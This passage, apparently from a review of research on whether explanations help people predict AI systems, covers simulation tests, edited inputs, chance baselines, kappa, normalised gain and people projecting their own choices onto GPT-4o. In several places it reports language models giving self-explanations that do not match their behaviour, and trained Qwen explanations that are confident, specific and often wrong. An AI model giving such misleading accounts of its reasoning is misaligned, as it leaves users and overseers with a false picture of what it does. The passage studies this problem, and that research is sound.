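| Attribution | On view | 85.8 | 94.7 | 83.8 |

The forest results show how much leakage can distort a score. When the attribution bars were visible, participants seemed to understand the classifier almost perfectly. Without the bars, the same people did no better than people who had never seen an explanation. In a preliminary study with 20 students, participants said they chose the class that seemed to have more total bar length in its favour, which requires a little visual arithmetic but no knowledge of forests or the classifier.

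The evidence that people learned something lasting is weaker. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report as a general trend that people who had trained with explanations significantly outperformed the others even when the explanations were hidden. But only one of the six such comparisons in their detailed results, importance bars for wine, is significant. People who had trained with explanations did better in five of the six, and the study could easily have missed a real benefit because only about one participant in seven was in the group without explanations, which would be roughly 16 people per dataset.

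*CoAX* therefore doesn't change the earlier conclusion that explanations rarely improve people's predictions for new, unexplained inputs. The clearest exception is still the husky classifier, whose simple rule was easy to guess from the heatmaps.

Not all researchers have adopted the 2020 precautions. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted text classifiers' outputs on test items while seeing an explanation of each one. The classifiers were 80 to 90 per cent accurate on these items, so anyone who could classify the texts correctly would have scored about as high without learning anything about the system. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted the same action again. Their accuracy improved significantly,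 but this design cannot show whether they could have predicted the agent's action in a new situation.

Hiding the explanation means that people have to remember it. Hase and Bansal's participants complained about this, and in *Rules or Weights?* Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people predicted significantly less accurately when they had to recall a decision tree than when they could read it. A low score may mean that someone understood the explanation but forgot it. Letting people look back at explained examples, as Colin and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem without revealing the answers to the test.

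## Predicting the response to an edited input

Anna can keep predicting the decisions on new applications correctly as long as low earners also have heavy debts. An edit separates income from debt. When the tester raises the eleventh applicant's debts to 30,000 and leaves his income unchanged, any change in the decision must come from the debts. If Anna still predicts "approve", she evidently believes that debts of this size make no difference.

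Researchers regard edits as a more direct test of causal beliefs than new inputs. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) note that people commonly judge causes by imagining what would have happened under different conditions. A tester could learn as much from two real loan applicants with the same income and different debts, but an edit creates such a pair directly. The edit must change only one thing, which is easy on a loan form but hard in a sentence, where a new word can alter several things at once. People who know the original output can also simply guess that the edit will make no difference.

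### Making the edit oneself

Hase and Bansal's participants judged edits that the researchers had made. People asked to find an edit that flips the output must decide for themselves which attribute to change, in which direction and how far.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues used this form in *Rules or Weights?*, with 340 online participants and two neural networks. One network rated wines as high or low quality and the other classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six attributes. Some participants saw a weight for each attribute. Multiplying each attribute's value by its weight and adding the results gives a total whose sign indicates the class. A second group saw a decision tree, and a third sometimes saw weights and sometimes a tree. All participants first did 40 forward simulation trials with feedback, then 40 trials in which they changed one attribute to flip the output. They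 could see the explanation in some trials but not in others.

On wine, participants with weights flipped the output in 43.6 per cent of trials, significantly more often than those with trees, who flipped it in 26.8 per cent. On mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that this task is inherently harder than forward simulation, where the tree group predicted 74.8 per cent of wine outputs correctly with the tree visible. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a guess between two outputs will be right half the time, while moving a slider at random may change the output far less often. Some cases may also have no solution. In a preliminary study, one student moved a wine's alcohol content to its minimum and found that, according to the weights, even that would not change its class.

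The 24 students in the preliminary study thought aloud as they chose their edits. One had a mushroom with a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for height. He divided 290 by 90, got "3 point something", and decided to reduce the height by 4, which brings the total to −70. Others avoided the arithmetic and adjusted the attribute that seemed most influential until they thought the output would flip. With a tree, students changed the attribute tested at the top or the bottom. Some repeated a change from an earlier trial, whether or not it suited the new case.

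The student with the mushroom reasoned correctly from the weights, but he could still have failed. The weights and trees only approximated the networks, matching their outputs on 90 per cent of the original cases, so a change that just crosses the tree's threshold may not cross the network's. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer simulation of their participants, which flipped more outputs when it pushed its edits further past the threshold. The instructions asked people to move the slider as little as possible, and so penalised those who followed the explanation exactly. This may partly explain why the tree group, who had exact thresholds to aim for and made smaller changes, did badly on wine.

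The score can also overstate a person's understanding, because it only records whether the output flipped. Ben knows only that larger debts count against an applicant, but he could get anyone refused by adding a million to their debts.

### What follows from "all birds can fly"

Suppose a chatbot answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it correctly says they can't, its explanation has misled the reader about how it handles such questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* to test the written explanations of OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

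The target system first answered a question and explained its answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote follow-up questions related to the explanation. For each follow-up, three online workers judged whether the explanation implied an answer. They could use common sense to fill gaps, so that "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?". If the explanation implied no answer, the follow-up didn't count. Chen and colleagues calculated two scores from the rest:

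precision = (follow-ups where the implied answer matches the system's answer) ÷ (follow-ups with an implied answer)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of follow-ups with an implied answer)

A chatbot might explain an answer by saying "all birds can fly" and then be asked whether penguins, ostriches, sparrows, hawks and bats can fly. The explanation implies "yes" for the first four. The bat question isn't counted because bats aren't birds. If the chatbot answers "yes" for sparrows and hawks and "no" for penguins and ostriches, two of the four answers match the explanation, so precision is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. All four answers are correct, but the explanation was a poor guide to them.

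To calculate generality, Chen and colleagues measured similarity in several ways. One was to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of different words in the pair, ignoring function words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can hawks fly?" share one word out of three. The same is true of every other pair, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The explanation "eagles can fly" would cover only questions like "Can young eagles fly?" and "Can bald eagles fly?", which share two words out of four, so its generality would be 0.5. A narrow explanation like this one can be perfectly precise and still give people little information.

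In one case from the experiment, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. But it answered "no" to the follow-up question of whether it was hard to find pork belly there.

The main test used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5's explanations. For GPT-4, it was 81.1 per cent when the system reasoned before answering and 83.9 per cent when it justified its answer afterwards. Chen and colleagues consider this low for questions with only two possible answers. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to an online post, precision was between 85 and 93 per cent, but GPT-4 made those predictions instead of people.

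Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without the explanations, so it is hard to judge how low these figures are. On average, the systems answered 75.9 per cent of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If they did about as well on the follow-ups, someone who knew all the right answers but read no explanations would have correctly predicted their answers nearly as often as the workers did. But the explanations clearly influenced the predictions. When Chen and colleagues made the system justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent.

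Workers also rated the plausibility of four explanations of each answer, meaning how factually correct and coherent they seemed. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02), so an explanation that people found convincing was no more likely to help them predict the system. Unreliable ratings can't be the reason, since different workers' ratings correlated with one another at nearly 0.4. Chen and colleagues warn that training language models to produce explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more informative. In their slides for the published version, they add that human-written explanations were far more precise.

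*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) supplies the missing baseline as Hase and Bansal did, with one prediction before the explanation and one after it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a similar comparison with newer systems, using five language models as the predictors. The predictors did no better with explanations from two Qwen models than with the original exchange alone. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

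### Seven ways to edit a question

Hong and Roth asked 28 student volunteers to predict how a "robot", which was actually GPT-4, would answer follow-up questions to 50 items from StrategyQA. The volunteers saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the follow-up, and had to choose "yes" or "no" even if they were guessing. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a reason for their prediction. In a second round, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

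Each item had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of them freely. The other four applied fixed kinds of edit, which Hong and Roth derived from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. The table shows the results and how often each kind of edit changed the system's answer in a larger set of questions.

| Edit | Example | Answer changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
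|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity word changed | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 40% | 82% | 84% |
| Key term replaced | "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "… a sports car?" | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| Facts added | "Is this animal a good pet?" gains "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger" | 35% | 76% | 82% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 50% | 56% | 54% |
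| Written by GPT-4 | | 53% | 46% | 47% |
| Premise changed | "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about a France with a president and no king | 53% | 36% | 40% |
| All | | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With explanations, overall accuracy rose by two percentage points and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and language models. They give no significance test for the human gain, but a rough one is easy to calculate.

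They count 100 questions for each kind of edit. If that means 100 in each round, each overall accuracy comes from 700 predictions. Treating these as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.614 × 0.386 ÷ 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 ÷ 700) ≈ 0.026

The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from about −3 to +7 points. If the 100 questions cover both rounds together, there were only 350 predictions per round, and the interval runs from −5 to +9. Either way, the gain is well within sampling error.

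This calculation ignores that both rounds used the same questions, and a paired comparison can be more sensitive. A gain of two points on 700 predictions is a net gain of 14 correct answers, which would be statistically significant only if no more than about 50 predictions in total had switched between right and wrong. Hong and Roth do not report how many switched, though they describe switches in both directions. They acknowledge that the study has little power to detect small effects. As in Hase and Bansal's test, everyone also saw the explanations in the second round, so even a reliable gain could have come from a second look at the question.

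Confidence rose much more, by over a point on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may also come from seeing the questions twice. The instructions may have contributed too, because one passage describes the explanation as the robot's reasoning for the follow-up question, when it was the reasoning for the original question. Still, people became considerably surer of their predictions with little or no improvement in accuracy.

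### How the choice of edits decides the result

Accuracy varied far more with the kind of edit than with whether people saw an explanation. Without an explanation, the same participants predicted GPT-4 correctly 78 per cent of the time on the first three kinds of edit in the table and 49 per cent of the time, about the same as tossing a coin, on the last four. A tester's choice of edits can therefore greatly change the estimate of how well people predict the same system.

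The three easy kinds of follow-up also changed the system's answer least often. Many were close to paraphrases, and participants wrote that they expected the same answer to nearly the same question. They were usually right, so the explanation could do little except confirm a prediction they had already made. For example, one participant found that GPT-4's remarks about the animals at the National Zoo in Washington supported the answer they already expected.

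Follow-ups that changed a premise were difficult for the opposite reason. Hong and Roth had GPT-4 write them by looking for a condition that would reverse the original answer. For example, one original question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the answer was "no". The follow-up supposed that someone had modified the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. A reader who takes this at face value would expect "yes", but GPT-4 might still answer "no" because an Oscar is an award. Its explanation of the original answer mentions both the different shapes and weights and the purpose of an Oscar, so it supports either prediction.

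Participants predicted GPT-4's answer correctly only 36 per cent of the time when the edit changed a premise, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that they shared an often mistaken expectation of how GPT-4 would respond. Explanations seldom helped, because they justified the original answer and often didn't mention the condition that the edit changed. One participant noted that GPT-4's answer about whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 depended on "all conditions" aligning, and had no idea what it would answer if one changed.

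Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied to the follow-up, but they could also mislead people. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this case to show how a detail can be persuasive without determining the system's next answer.

The three language models that wrote follow-ups freely were instructed to ask questions whose answers they could confidently guess from the original answer. People still predicted GPT-4's answers to these questions correctly only 46 to 58 per cent of the time. The inferences the models chose as easy were evidently not always easy for people, or not always ones that GPT-4 made. This also matters for Chen and colleagues' precision scores, which depend on follow-ups written by language models too. Chen and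 colleagues acknowledge that a different set of follow-ups could change their results.

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions, and the explanations seemed to help them a lot. Accuracy rose by an average of about 31 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But unlike the human participants, the models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer.

Most of the gain came from the models declining fewer questions. For instance, step-by-step explanations raised GPT-3.5's overall accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers to follow-ups written by GPT-4 from 47.6 to 80.7 per cent. The share of questions it answered rose from 56.6 to 91.4 per cent, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84.3 to 88.2 per cent. If its accuracy on answered questions had not improved, its overall accuracy would still have reached 77 per cent. The explanations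 made the models answer more often, much as they made people more confident. On the items that people had also judged, the models' predictions agreed with theirs only about 60 per cent of the time.

### Heatmaps designed to be helpful

If an explanation doesn't help people, it may just be a bad explanation. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tried to rule this out by designing an explanation themselves. Their 43 participants, all with some experience of machine learning, worked with an image classifier that detected buses and trains. They saw an image, the classifier's output and a copy of the image with a large random rectangle blurred, and predicted whether the blur would change the output. Each person studied 32 examples and then answered 12 questions.

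One group had no explanations. Other groups saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, either with the examples only or with both the examples and the questions. Two more groups saw an "oracle" heatmap, which Im and colleagues drew according to simple rules. It highlighted a vehicle in the image if the classifier had detected a bus or train, and otherwise had highlighting scattered at random. People could infer that blurring the vehicle might make the classifier miss it, and that no blur would make the classifier detect a vehicle where it had found none.

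Without explanations, participants answered 56.9 per cent of the questions correctly. Those who had the oracle throughout got 68.1 per cent, and those who had it only with the examples got 54.2 per cent. Neither result differs significantly from the result without explanations (p = 0.171 and p = 0.740), and the real heatmaps made no significant difference either.

These results are weaker evidence against explanations than they appear. Each of the seven groups had only about six people, so the gap between 56.9 and 68.1 per cent is a difference of eight answers out of 72. Im and colleagues set a strict significance threshold to allow for multiple comparisons, and a gain would have needed to be around 20 points to meet it. They acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect small improvements.

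The oracle was also less informative than its name suggests, because participants already knew whether the classifier had detected a bus or train and could usually see where the vehicle was. The heatmap couldn't show how much of a bus the blur had to cover before the classifier failed to detect it.

At the end, Im and colleagues asked participants to describe how the classifier worked. In the group without explanations, 83 per cent mentioned that a blur never changed the output when the classifier had found no bus or train, compared with 33 per cent of those with the oracle and 12.5 per cent of those with the other heatmaps. Some participants with those heatmaps proposed elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour, so the heatmaps may have distracted them from a simple pattern. But the people who described the pattern did not fully use it. About half of the test images contained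 no bus or train, so anyone who applied the pattern to those and guessed on the rest would have scored roughly 75 per cent.

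## Chance baselines and ways to score well without understanding

In a prediction test with k possible outputs, someone who picks one at random can expect to score 1/k, however often the system gives each output. Suppose the loan classifier approves 75 per cent of applicants and Anna tosses a coin for each one. On average, she predicts half of the approvals and half of the refusals correctly, so she can expect to score 50 per cent.

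But people rarely guess like this, and someone who doesn't understand the system can often score much higher than 1/k. In the picture-question experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 1/k was 0.1 per cent, but always giving the system's most common answer would have scored 31.4 per cent. A worker who scored 20 per cent would have done 200 times better than random guessing, but worse than someone who gave that most common answer every time.

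The table lists four strategies that require no knowledge of how the system reaches its outputs.

| Strategy | Expected score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Name the commonest output | Share of items with that output | Equal numbers of each output |
| Give the correct answer | The system's accuracy on the items | Equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs |
| Repeat the answer to the unedited input | Share of edits that leave the output unchanged | Edits that change the output half the time |
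| Give one's own answer | Share of items on which person and system agree | Items on which they disagree, or a record of the person's own answers |

### Naming the commonest output

If a person names the same output every time, their score is that output's share of the items. If they switch between outputs at random, their expected score is a weighted average of those shares, which can't be higher than the largest one. Always naming the most common output is therefore the best strategy for someone who doesn't look at the items. If the classifier approves 75 per cent of the items, Anna scores 75 per cent by always saying "approve". If she says "approve" at random three-quarters of the time, to match the classifier's approval rate, she can expect only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 per cent.

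A participant who always guesses the most common output must know which output that is, but she could learn this from a few past decisions. A tester can prevent this strategy from scoring well by using equal numbers of approvals and refusals, which lowers her score to 1/k, where k is the number of possible outputs.

Another option is to keep the items as they are and correct the score afterwards. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

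kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the ordinary score. Expected agreement is the score the person would get if they made the same number of predictions of each kind but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a score equal to expected agreement.

Suppose the classifier approves 15 of 20 applicants, and Anna correctly predicts 12 of the 15 approvals and 3 of the 5 refusals. Her score is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. She said "approve" 14 times and "refuse" 6 times, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.375. If she had said "approve" all 20 times, she would also have scored 0.75, but the expected agreement would have been 0.75 too, and kappa would have been 0.

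Kappa can mislead when a tester compares systems that give a particular output at different rates, because it can change even when people predict each output equally well. For example, a person might correctly predict 90 per cent of a classifier's approvals and 90 per cent of its refusals. If the classifier approves half of the applicants, kappa is 0.80. If it approves 95 per cent of them, the person's accuracy is still 90 per cent, but the agreement expected by chance rises to 0.824 and kappa falls to 0.43.

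### Giving the correct answer

Kappa also does not correct for the true-label strategy. Suppose a system answers yes/no questions, says "yes" half the time, and is right 90 per cent of the time, with its errors split evenly between "yes" and "no". A person who knows the subject but nothing about the system gives the correct answer each time and so matches the system on 90 per cent of the items. Expected agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.80, which looks like an excellent grasp of the system.

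More generally, suppose the system is right on a share a of the items and the person knows the correct answer on a share c. With two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the expected score is

score = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

A person who knows 95 per cent of the answers would therefore match this system on 86 per cent of the items (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05).

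If the tester chooses equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, a is 0.5 and the formula gives 50 per cent whatever the person knows. The expert who scored 90 per cent now predicts all the correct outputs and none of the errors. Hase and Bansal balanced their items within each kind of output, so always naming the same output would also have scored 50 per cent in their test.

Suppose that someone scores 70 per cent on the balanced set and predicts all the correct outputs. If e is the share of the system's errors they foresee, then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e = 0.7, so e is 0.4. On the original mix of items, this person would score 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 94 per cent, only four points above the expert, who foresees no errors. On the balanced set, the gap is 20 points. The balanced set also gives a more precise estimate of e. A sample of 100 items from the original mix contains about ten errors, so an estimate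 of 40 per cent has a standard error of about 15 points. With the 50 errors in a balanced set of 100, the standard error is about seven points.

But a total of 70 per cent on the balanced set doesn't show that someone foresees 40 per cent of the errors, because a person who predicts 80 per cent of the correct outputs and 60 per cent of the errors gets the same total. In ordinary use that person would score 78 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6), which is lower than the score of the expert who knows nothing about the system. A tester should therefore report the scores for correct outputs and errors separately.

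A balanced set no longer resembles ordinary use, because errors are five times as common in it as in the system's normal work. The tester also has to go through about 500 items to find 50 errors. The tester can estimate the score for ordinary use by weighting the two halves by their normal frequencies, as in the calculations above, but this assumes that people would predict the same way if errors were rare.

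People who know that a test set is balanced will probably predict differently than they would in daily use. Hase and Bansal used a screening test to check that their participants understood the balancing. When half of the outputs are wrong, it makes sense to predict an error if the evidence even slightly favours one. When only one output in ten is wrong, predicting an error is the better bet only if the evidence is more than nine times as likely to occur with an error as with a correct output. A person who adjusts sensibly to the balanced set will therefore predict many more errors than they would in daily use.

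A tester can avoid the problem by choosing a task on which people don't know the correct answer. The leaf task that Colin and colleagues used came close. But this requirement rules out most of the tasks people use AI systems for.

### Repeating the original answer

In counterfactual simulation, a person who always assumes that the edit makes no difference has an expected score equal to the share of edits that leave the output unchanged.

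This share can vary a lot between sets of edits. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. They had a language model predict what the target system would answer without the cue. The target system, gpt-oss-120b, changed its answer 35 per cent of the time on average with one set of six cues, and 16 per cent with another set of six. A predictor who always says the cue made no difference would score 65 per cent on the first set and 84 per cent on the second, without understanding the system any better.

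For this reason, Hase and Potts did not use accuracy as their main measure for these edits. They used the geometric mean of two shares:

G-mean = √(share of changed answers recognised × share of unchanged answers recognised)

A predictor who always says "no change" recognises none of the changed answers, so their G-mean is 0 with either set of cues. The chance level is higher, at 0.5, because someone who tosses a coin recognises half of the changed answers and half of the unchanged ones, which gives √(0.5 × 0.5).

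Half of Hase and Bansal's edits changed the output, so always repeating the original output would have scored 50 per cent. In Hong and Roth's study, repetition would have scored 60 to 65 per cent on the three easy kinds of edit and 47 to 50 per cent on the other four, if the participants' questions were typical of the larger set. Even without explanations, participants did much better than this on the easy edits, so they must have recognised some of the changes. On the difficult ones, they scored about the same as someone who ignored the edit would have.

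Hong and Roth also measured repetition directly in the language models that made predictions in their study. They counted how often a model's prediction matched the original answer, first for all items and then for only those where the original answer was wrong. A perfect predictor repeats the original answer exactly as often as the system does, so a high count suggests a problem only if the predictor repeats the answer much more often than the system.

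### Measuring the gain over a first attempt

When people predict once without an explanation and once with it, a strategy they use both times adds the same amount to both scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes its effect.

A difference of five points is harder to achieve when the first score is 90 per cent than when it is 60, because there is less room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

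normalised gain = (score with explanation − score without) ÷ (1 − score without)

In the earlier example, Anna matched the classifier on 12 of 20 cases without written rationales and on 15 with them. Her normalised gain is (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, so the rationales closed 37.5 per cent of the gap between her first score and a perfect one. The formula has the same form as kappa, but its baseline is Anna's first score instead of the score expected by chance.

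The measure is unreliable when the first score is high. If Ben goes from 18 cases to 19, his normalised gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5. This is higher than Anna's, even though he got only one more case right and she got three more. If he had slipped to 17, his normalised gain would have been −0.5. Losses also have no fixed limit, although gains can't exceed 1. Someone who falls from 19 cases to 17 has a normalised gain of −2. Mayne and colleagues warn that the variance grows as the denominator shrinks.

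Normalising can also reverse a ranking. Mayne and colleagues had language models predict other language models' answers with and without their explanations. Explanations from Qwen 3 8B raised accuracy by 8.1 points and those from Gemini 3 Flash by 7.8, but Gemini 3 Flash had the higher normalised gain (31 per cent, compared with 29) because its answers were easier to predict even without explanations. Both rankings are valid because the gain in points measures how many more answers the predictors got right, while the normalised gain measures that increase as a share of the answers they originally got wrong.

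The denominator assumes that a perfect score is possible. If the system's answers vary between runs, there is a noise ceiling, which is the best score any predictor could reach. Mayne and colleagues estimated it for two of their target systems. Qwen3-32B had a normalised gain of 35.6 per cent out of a possible 77.8, and Gemma 3 27B had 34.9 out of a possible 91.0. Qwen's explanations therefore produced about 46 per cent of the achievable gain and Gemma's about 38 per cent, even though the two normalised gains were nearly equal.

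The result also depends on what people know in the first round. In the main experiment by Mayne and colleagues, predictors always knew the system's answer to the original question, and Qwen 3 0.6B had the lowest normalised gain of all 18 systems. In another version, first-round predictors saw only the new question, and Qwen 3 0.6B had the highest gain of the Qwen 3 systems. It gave nearly the same answer to everything, so predictors could learn much of what they needed from its original answer, and the gain in the second version included the benefit of seeing that answer.

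A first round does not correct for the true-label strategy if the explanations teach people the subject. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 per cent of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and a reader knows 70 per cent of the answers. If the reader predicts the answers they believe to be correct, they match the chatbot on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 per cent of the questions. After reading explanations full of relevant facts, they may know 95 per cent of the answers and match it on 86 per cent. Their normalised gain is 0.20 ÷ 0.34, or 0.59, though they have learned only about the subject. On a set balanced between right and wrong outputs, they would score 50 per cent both times.

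### Giving one's own answer

A person who gives their own answer as the prediction scores whenever the system agrees with them. On factual questions, this differs from the true-label strategy only when the person is wrong, so the score depends on whether the person and the system make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right on 90 per cent of a set of yes/no questions. They agree on 80 per cent of the questions if they make their mistakes on different ones, and on all of them if the same trick questions mislead both.

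A person who shares all the system's mistakes can predict every output by giving their own answers, even if the test balances right and wrong outputs. To control for this, the tester has to know what the person would answer. In another part of their study, Hase and Potts kept only edited questions on which the target system and the predictor disagreed about the correct answer. With two options, a predictor that always gives its own answer then scores zero, but one that always gives the opposite scores 100 per cent. It would be safer to mix in some questions on which the system and the predictor agree.

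Instructions are a weaker control. Hong and Roth told their participants to predict the robot's answer rather than state their own belief. But someone who has no idea what the robot will do may have only their own belief to base a prediction on.

Questions about preferences, such as how much money to give away, have no correct answer that people could give as their prediction. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, used such questions to measure how closely people's predictions of an AI's choices follow their own choices. In January 2025, they recruited 300 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Participants first made nine choices that affected their pay. They then predicted the average choice an AI chatbot made when told to decide on behalf of a busy human user. They saw the chatbot's instructions, earned ten cents for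 each prediction within 10 per cent of its average choice, and received no feedback until the end.

The chatbot was GPT-4o, though participants weren't told this. He and colleagues had the model state its choice without reasoning first, and calculated the average from the probabilities it assigned to different answers.

Two of the problems were about risk. For example, participants could wager some of 100 tokens for a 35 per cent chance of tripling the wager. In the one about patience, participants said how many tokens in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days. Four were about sharing tokens with a stranger. The last two were strategic. One was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earned ten tokens more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both earned more if both cooperated than if both defected. In the other, participants chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever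 came closest to two-thirds of the average won. The table gives the averages, along with two parameters, r and ρ (rho).

| Problem | People's choice | Prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager from 100 tokens | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Wager from 200 tokens | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens required for waiting | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
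| Gift from 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Gift from 100, doubled for recipient | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Gift from 100, halved for recipient | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Two-thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

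In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. This is projection, which means predicting the target system from what people in general, or oneself, would do or find hard. He and colleagues separate the two kinds with a simple model of a person's prediction:

prediction = average human choice + r × (GPT-4o's choice − average human choice) + ρ × (own choice − average human choice)

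The parameter r measures how much of the difference between GPT-4o and humans people anticipate. An r of 1 means they anticipate all of it, and an r of 0 means they expect GPT-4o to choose as the average person does. The parameter ρ measures how much individuals project their own tastes. If ρ is 0, generous and selfish people make the same prediction on average. If ρ is 1, someone who gives away ten tokens more than average also predicts a gift ten tokens larger. A person with correct beliefs has an r of 1 and a ρ of 0, while someone who predicts their own answer has an r of 0 and a ρ of 1.

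When giving away part of 100 tokens, GPT-4o gave 21.7 tokens more than the average person. People anticipated about a fifth of this difference, so their average prediction was 31.7. With a ρ of 0.35, someone who would give away half of the tokens would be expected to predict about 40, and someone who would give nothing about 22. Both are predicting the same number, so the difference between their predictions can't come from knowledge of GPT-4o.

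He and colleagues estimate r by dividing the distance between the average prediction and the average human choice by the sum of that distance and the distance between the average prediction and GPT-4o's choice. This calculation ignores the direction of the error. In the first row of the table, GPT-4o wagered less than people did, but people predicted that it would wager more. The calculation gives an r of 0.15, when the model behind r would imply a negative value.

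People did not simply repeat their own answers, since every ρ is well below 1. ρ also reflects more than memory of their earlier choices. When participants predicted how much GPT-4o would give away from 200 tokens, a problem they had not faced themselves, those who had been generous in the other sharing problems predicted larger gifts. Choices about risk explained little of the variation. This suggests that participants projected a trait, such as generosity, and not just a number. When He and colleagues corrected for noise in people's choices, the estimates of ρ for the risk and sharing problems rose from 0.35–0.49 to 0.41–0.55.

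A correlation of this kind can arise without projection. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, someone who works out that a low number is best may choose one and also expect a capable chatbot to work it out. But this can't explain the results for the sharing problems, where there is no correct amount to give.

### Predicting people and other chatbots

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choice of other participants. Their predictions followed their own choices about as much as predictions for GPT-4o had. The ratio of ρ for GPT-4o to ρ for people averaged 0.87 and ranged from 0.63 to 1.24 across the problems.

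Yet their average predictions were much more accurate. They expected others to give away 23.9 of 100 tokens, and the real average was 20.1. He and colleagues don't emphasise this difference, because the two groups took part at different times and differed in age and other respects. But we would expect it if people predict everyone's behaviour from their own, because individual errors in both directions largely cancel out when the target is the average person, but not when the target behaves differently from people.

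The same predictions can look accurate or inaccurate depending on the chatbot they are compared with. He and colleagues also compared the predictions with the choices of three other systems. GPT-4o-mini gave away 31.4 of 100 tokens, almost exactly the average prediction of 31.7, and r for this problem rose from 0.20 to 0.94. Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with a prediction of 51.2. If a tester had happened to choose either of these pairings of system and problem, people would have seemed, as a group, to understand the chatbot very well, even though they had not been thinking of that system.

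Experience with AI mattered little. He and colleagues found no significant difference in ρ between participants who used generative AI at least two days a week and those who used it less, or between paying subscribers and everyone else. People who had used a chatbot projected slightly more than those who had not. No measure of experience predicted more accurate answers about GPT-4o. The data don't rule out some benefit, because ρ could be as much as 0.16 lower among frequent users, against a typical value of about 0.4. Using a chatbot to write emails teaches people little about how it would gamble. The 11 per cent of participants who copied text from the page, and may have pasted it into a chatbot, made errors about 15 per cent smaller than other participants did.

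He and colleagues work out how projection could harm people who let an AI decide for them. Suppose someone who acts without studying a problem is typically off by 10 from their ideal choice, and studying it would take too long. They have an r of 0.2, so they think the AI's error is a fifth of its real size. If the AI is off by 60, they expect an error of 12 and decide for themselves. If its developer aligns it better with people and reduces the error to 40, they expect an error of 8 and hand over the decision. The better alignment therefore leaves them off by 40 instead of 10.

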